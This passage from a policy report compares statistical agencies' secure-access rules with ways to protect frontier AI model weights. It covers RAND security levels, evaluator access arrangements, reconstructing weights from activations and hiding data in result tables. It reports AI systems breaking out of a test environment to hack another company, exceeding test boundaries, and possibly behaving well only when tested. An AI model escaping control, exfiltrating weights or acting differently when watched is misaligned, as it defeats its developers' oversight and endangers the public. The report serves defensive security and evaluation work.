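The agencies' critics worried mainly about curious or dishonest researchers, but weights also attract organised thieves. RAND interviewed 32 experts on security and AI, sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and set a security level to match each class. The table lists some of the protections for each level. Those for the top level come from the draft SL5 Standard.

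| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of protection for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls and a log of who used the files |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying harder |
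| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits on output; no devices near the equipment |
| SL5 | Most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states | A network with no outside connection; a capped enclave |

The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 must also meet the requirements of every lower level. RAND defines SL5 cautiously, as the level of a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop such operations. Its experts agreed much more about what weaker attackers could do than about what states could do. Many of the national security experts said that the public never hears of most attacks by well-resourced states, so RAND warned that estimates based only on known attacks would be too low.

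These levels are still the common reference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say they build on the levels without replacing them. They add a parallel set for know-how, and an organisation can choose different levels for weights and know-how. The SL5 Standard works out the top level in detail, since companies would have to start on buildings and hardware years in advance. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national effort to get there in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Nevo expects threats from states and from weaker groups that AI models will make more capable.

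Thiergart and colleagues describe the strongest attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who can spend several years and up to a billion dollars on one operation. They explain that a state would go that far because a model that can do AI research by itself could speed up development of its successors, so a government may want to obtain it or stop a rival from having it. Governments may want survey records too, for instance to find out about particular people, but a copy of a labour force survey would not give them a new capability.

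A statistical agency vetting a researcher mostly asks whether they are likely to be careless or tempted. A facility with valuable weights also has to ask whether someone else could bribe or threaten an honest researcher, or get an agent approved as one. RAND includes bribery, threats and planted agents in its list of 38 ways to steal weights, along with password theft and break-ins by armed groups. In the formula N × p × h, p is the average chance that a researcher exposes something. A patient attacker would look for the most vulnerable of the N researchers, so the real risk could be high even if p is low. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private companies can vet people well enough without a government's help.

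They also ban wireless devices in the secure area, along with cameras and microphones like those used for video meetings. The Census Bureau inspects home offices by video, which would break this rule.

### The harm from one copy

The harm from a leak of survey records depends on how much is taken. If someone copies a tenth of a file, roughly a tenth of the people in it are exposed, and the agency's other files are unaffected. A small part of a model's weights is nearly worthless, but a thief with a complete copy can make more copies and run the model anywhere, so a facility has failed if even one attempt to take all the weights succeeds.

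Stolen model weights, like leaked survey records, can't be recalled. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. A diagnosis in a survey record may stay sensitive for life, whereas a stolen model loses its commercial value as better ones appear, so a cap only has to outlast that value. But a model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so after its developer has replaced it.

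Access to a model is also valuable without its weights. Google's security researchers found criminals selling access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting. Some sellers promised a free replacement if the company blocked the account. The buyers never receive the weights, so limiting outgoing data would not stop them.

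Someone in an approved research session could misuse the model in the same way. The risk may be higher than with a public account, because researchers sometimes need to study a version without its usual refusals. A page of instructions for attacking a computer network is about 3 kilobytes, and neither the room nor the cap would stop it. The nearest equivalent in a statistical data centre is a researcher who looks up her former husband, which harms only one person.

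In one respect, however, misuse of the model is easier to catch than a search like hers, because a request for help with an attack appears in plain words in the server's log. RAND's third level includes automated and manual monitoring for malicious requests, which works wherever the researcher sits. This monitoring would be harder to apply to researchers approved to study how the model responds to dangerous requests.

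The model itself can also cause harm during a session. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its AI systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). A survey file can't run commands, so no statistical agency has had to plan for this. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out or sabotage research as a kind of insider. They expect the defences against states, including the cap on outgoing data, to cover much of this risk, but their first draft has no measures designed specifically for it.

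## Supervised access to model weights and the rules that could carry over

A developer that keeps a model's weights secret can still let outsiders study the model. In the arrangements that developers and evaluators described in 2025 and 2026, the outsiders mostly sent the model text and read its answers, while the weights stayed with the developer. Access can go further than this, and there are four main kinds:

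- Queries: the researcher sends text and reads the replies.
- Activations: the researcher also reads the intermediate numbers behind a reply.
- Fine-tuning: the researcher trains the model further on chosen examples, which changes the weights.
- Weights: the researcher can open or copy the file itself.

Access by queries alone is called black-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as typical of outside evaluations.

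### Government institutes and contracted evaluators

In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent, a product in which a model operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had early access and later attacked the released version. It found two security flaws and combined them with a method for hijacking the model. The attack worked about half the time. CAISI did this work on the product and did not need the model's weights.

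The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deeper access to OpenAI's systems. TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that AISI tested versions of the models with some protections removed and could read the written reasoning of the models OpenAI uses for monitoring. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. TMCnet's summary doesn't mention access to weights, activations or fine-tuning, or say where AISI's staff worked.

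Developers also bring in private evaluators before a launch. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model and the final release candidates. The groups it worked with included Apollo Research and METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. OpenAI says it has supported such tests since GPT-4.

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training, so "providing" one could mean handing over the file. It more likely means letting the evaluator query that version of the model, but OpenAI did not say which in its answer.

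Evaluators can also learn about a model without more access to it. For its October 2025 review of a risk report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same with "employee-like access". Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

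METR's staff had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Someone who can open the weights may be able to work out the architecture, so excluding the architecture suggests that METR's staff cannot open the weights. It is unclear from the news reports whether they can read activations or fine-tune a model.

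OpenAI had already tried a smaller version. From 21 July to 11 August, the safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. The researchers could use internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI's staff accompanied them on site and that their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises. This comes closest to a statistical safe room, although the researchers were studying the monitoring system rather than a model's weights.

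On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes many of the terms. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a secure on-site environment.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | Access described | Weights, activations or fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems | Not specified |
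| METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Answers sampled from checkpoints, records of the run | Queries; nothing further specified |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results | Not specified |
| Goodfire | How models work internally during training | Internal models and systems | Internal signals from training |

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what a model's internal numbers represent. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news report, lists internal signals from training among the things Goodfire can access, which probably means activations or something close to them. Goodfire will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. Goodfire therefore has the deepest view of the model among the teams with access, but its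 role least resembles an independent check.

### Safe rooms, remote enclaves and limited interfaces

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose a common way to describe levels of access. They warn that activations, and the gradients used in training, may help someone reconstruct the weights. Their remedies include interfaces that return only some of this information and having evaluators work on site.

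The toy model from the previous section shows how the reconstruction works if its two weights, a and b, are secret. Inputs of 2 and 3 give −2, so 2a + 3b = −2. Inputs of 1 and 1 give −0.5, so a + b = −0.5. Anyone who sees these inputs and outputs can solve the two equations to get a = 0.5 and b = −1.

Real layers contain more complicated steps, but they include large blocks that multiply and add in this way. To work out the weights of a block with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, a researcher would need the inputs and outputs for at least 10,000 tokens. At a byte per number, these come to 200 megabytes, twice the size of the block's 100 million weights. Under a cap on outgoing data, copying the activations would therefore take at least as long as copying the weights. But if an interface returned unlimited activations, a researcher could recover many of the weights without access to the file.

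A remote enclave would keep the weights inside a boundary like the one in the SL5 draft standard, but let researchers send code or commands from elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues also define clean rooms, where approved people can study sensitive material without taking it away, and clean teams, whose members may see the material but do not pass it on to colleagues who could exploit it.

Reuters reported that AI companies fear evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. A clean team would address this worry, which hardly arises with census records. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include a section on conflicts of interest and "cool off periods", presumably a wait before an assessor may join a competitor. Such terms are also needed because a supervised room can't stop people from later using what they remember.

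The main argument for remote enclaves is that more people could use them, for longer. After OpenAI's systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers initially had two days on site, later extended to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than that of human researchers. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, but the researchers themselves acknowledged this limit in their report. Remote access for several months could have let them read more of the material themselves.

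Developers can answer that an evaluator's computers give attackers another target. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, says that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Its members have an interest in limiting access, but even METR, one of the best-funded evaluators, had a key stolen, and a university team would probably be easier to attack.

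A neutral body could run the room instead, as universities host SafePods for data they don't own. But a room outside the developer's building would either be limited by the cap on outgoing data or need its own copy of the weights, which would give thieves a second target. The practical compromise may be a room on the developer's site whose rules and logs an outside body controls.

### Which statistical rules limit theft

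The statistical agencies wrote their rules to keep researchers from misusing a record or letting someone else see it. Some of these rules would also make model weights harder to steal.

*Priority by purpose.* ONS and Statistics Canada let people with the most urgent projects work from home first, which kept the number of home users small. Keeping the number small matters more for model weights, because an attacker needs to win over only one person. If each approved researcher had a 1 in 100 chance of giving in to a bribe or threat, the chance that at least one would give in is about 10% with 10 researchers (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and about 63% with 100.

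The agencies, however, mostly ranked research that was not about them. An AI company ranking proposals to examine its own models could put an embarrassing one last. Someone else should therefore rank the proposals, or the company should at least publish its reasons for the order.

At ONS, a project's most restricted dataset determines where the whole project can be done, so one restricted dataset can require the work to return to a secure room. This rule suits model weights well because parts that are harmless alone can be valuable together, such as a public model and the small set of additional weights that adapts it to a task. If a project uses an open model, a closed model and an unpublished set of such weights, the facility should apply the rules for the most sensitive of the three.

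The facility would also need a rule that the agencies lack, a limit on the total amount of data that all projects together can export from a model over time. With a cap of 100 megabytes a day, one project would need about 27 years to export a one-terabyte model, but ten projects with that allowance each could together do it in under three years.

*Remote execution* is the strongest of the agencies' methods for weights. It sends no desktop image, so the cap can stay low, and staff can inspect the code before running it.

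A dishonest researcher could still write code that hides weights in its results. A table with 10,000 cells and four unnecessary decimal places in each could carry about 17 kilobytes of hidden data. At one table a day, leaking a terabyte would take about 165,000 years. A secret technique could leak much faster, because a few lines of code fit easily into one table. Rounding the results would remove most of the room for hidden data, but the facility would also have to prevent the researcher's code from reading other internal files.

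Remote execution is also slow for exploratory work. Just as IAB lets researchers write their code on disguised records, a facility for AI models could let them write and test it on an open model of similar design. As with a dummy file, they could check whether the code works but not what the closed model would do.

### Consent, the first visit and the approved workplace

Requiring the data owner's consent protects weights, because a developer can refuse a project it considers dangerous. But in statistics the owner decides about research on other people's lives, whereas an AI developer decides about research on itself. OpenAI approves many of the assessors' team members and can choose which staff some of them talk to, according to Mother Jones. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that employees not on an approved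 list may contact Apollo's team, but the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to others.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said these terms made it easy for the company to hide what it wanted to. They may have had a grievance, but they had also worked closely with METR on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

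Anthropic has partly separated consent to access from control of the findings. It can demand that METR remove information in a few predefined categories, but it cannot block publication. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, without revealing the removed text. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the scheme sound stronger than it is, since examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it. Ritchie's proposal that data owners justify any rule stricter than home working could be adapted to require developers to explain any refusal of access.

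The US Census Bureau requires researchers to begin their first project in a centre. A similar rule for model weights would let the facility check in person that a researcher is the one it vetted, making it harder for an impostor with a stolen password to get an account. The facility could also base a team's remote limit on its on-site use. If a team took out 20 megabytes of results a day during a project on site, its remote limit could be set near that figure. The first project would reveal little about motives, because a patient spy would behave well throughout it.

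Requiring people to work from one approved place mainly guards against onlookers. Neither this rule nor a video inspection limits how much data can leave the server. The rule is still useful for protecting trade secrets, which an onlooker could learn at a glance. It could also stop a thief who logs in from elsewhere with a stolen password, but only if the server can detect where the login comes from, and Ritchie pointed out that it sometimes cannot.

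### Assigning a research team

Suppose four university researchers want to find out whether a closed model can distinguish tests from ordinary use, because a model that can might behave well only when it detects a test. They collect 2,000 texts, half that resemble safety tests and half that are ordinary requests, and want to compare the model's activations for the two groups.

They could do this with a probe, a simple formula that multiplies each activation in a layer by a number and adds up the results. A total above zero means "test" and a total below zero means "ordinary". They would choose the numbers using 1,000 of the texts and try the formula on the other 1,000. If it got 930 right, the layer probably contains information about whether a text is a test, since guessing would get about 500 right.

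As assumed in the previous section, the model has 100 layers with 10,000 one-byte activations each, so each token produces a megabyte of activations. If the 2,000 texts average 500 tokens, they contain a million tokens and produce a terabyte of activations, as much data as the whole model. A researcher could not be allowed to take all of that home. Keeping only one layer's activations for the last token of each text would cut it to 20 megabytes.

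The table is an invented example that divides the project into four parts and assigns a place to each. A real facility would need a scoring method like Statistics Canada's to make such judgements consistently.

| Part of the project | Model | Why it is or isn't sensitive | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and test the code | An open model | Anyone can already download the weights | The team's university |
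| Measure how well a probe works in each layer | Current closed model | Only 100 percentages leave | Remote execution |
| Browse activations to see why the probe makes mistakes | Older closed model | Researchers see internal details, but a stolen copy would be worth little | Remote desktop in an approved office |
| Change activations and watch how the behaviour changes | Newest model, without its usual refusals | The model could give dangerous answers, and a stolen copy would do great harm | Room in the same building as the weights |

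The third part needs a remote desktop because the team doesn't know in advance what to look for. Streaming the desktop image uses about 3.6 gigabytes in an eight-hour day, so a thief who could use all of that traffic to copy data would need about 278 working days to copy a terabyte. The developer might accept this risk for a model that competitors had already overtaken. If it didn't, the team would have to browse in the room or keep sending code.

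In the fourth part, the team would strengthen or weaken the signal that the probe found and check whether the model's behaviour changed. This test would provide the project's strongest evidence, because a probe can find information that the model never uses. It would also involve the newest model, the removal of its refusals and details of its internal workings, any one of which could justify using the room.

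If the team applied for all four parts as one project, the strictest-component rule would require everything to be kept in the room, including the code for the open model. The team should therefore apply for separate projects. Unlike the sociologist who wanted to link census and death records, these researchers lose little by separating the parts, because they can use a finding from one model when studying the next without combining the underlying files.

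Suppose the team then asks to take home the 20 megabytes of activations from the current model. The checker has to consider whether these would help reconstruct the weights. Even if the team also had the matching inputs to a block, 2,000 texts would give only 2,000 equations for the 10,000 unknown weights behind each output. That is too few to determine the weights exactly, although it might allow a rough approximation.

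A checker could apply a rule of thumb, like the minimum of ten people per published count, and keep the number of released examples well below the width of the layer. The checker would also have to track earlier releases, because five teams with 2,000 examples each would release 10,000 in total. The same problem arose with the two overlapping averages that together revealed the vet's income.

### Keeping the most capable models on site

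The newest model belongs in the room partly because researchers there can explore it with graphical tools while the developer keeps a low cap on outgoing data. Running a capable model at an evaluator's site would also add the risk that the model gets out of control. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside testing partners had found cases of a model going beyond the intended boundaries of a test. Some such tests deliberately use weaker safeguards to measure what a model can do. OpenAI's systems also broke out of its own test environment in July, so keeping a model on the developer's premises does not guarantee control. But a developer can watch one environment more closely than several, and can stop the model without first contacting another organisation.

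Travel is less of a burden for access to model weights than it was for access to statistical data. Canada's university centres had more than 2,200 users when they moved to a remote platform, whereas Anthropic's top level of access had six outside users in October 2026, few enough for a company to host on site.

But that number may be small because access is difficult, and the evaluators who can spend months in a company's offices are likely to be well funded or well connected. If on-site work were the only option, other researchers would depend on what this group chose to study and could not easily repeat its experiments. Remote execution on the newest model would let them check specific findings, even if they could not browse the weights.

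A developer could review each model every six months and allow access from an approved office, rather than only in the supervised room, once a stolen copy would add little to what anyone can already download. Models that could help someone build a weapon might never qualify.
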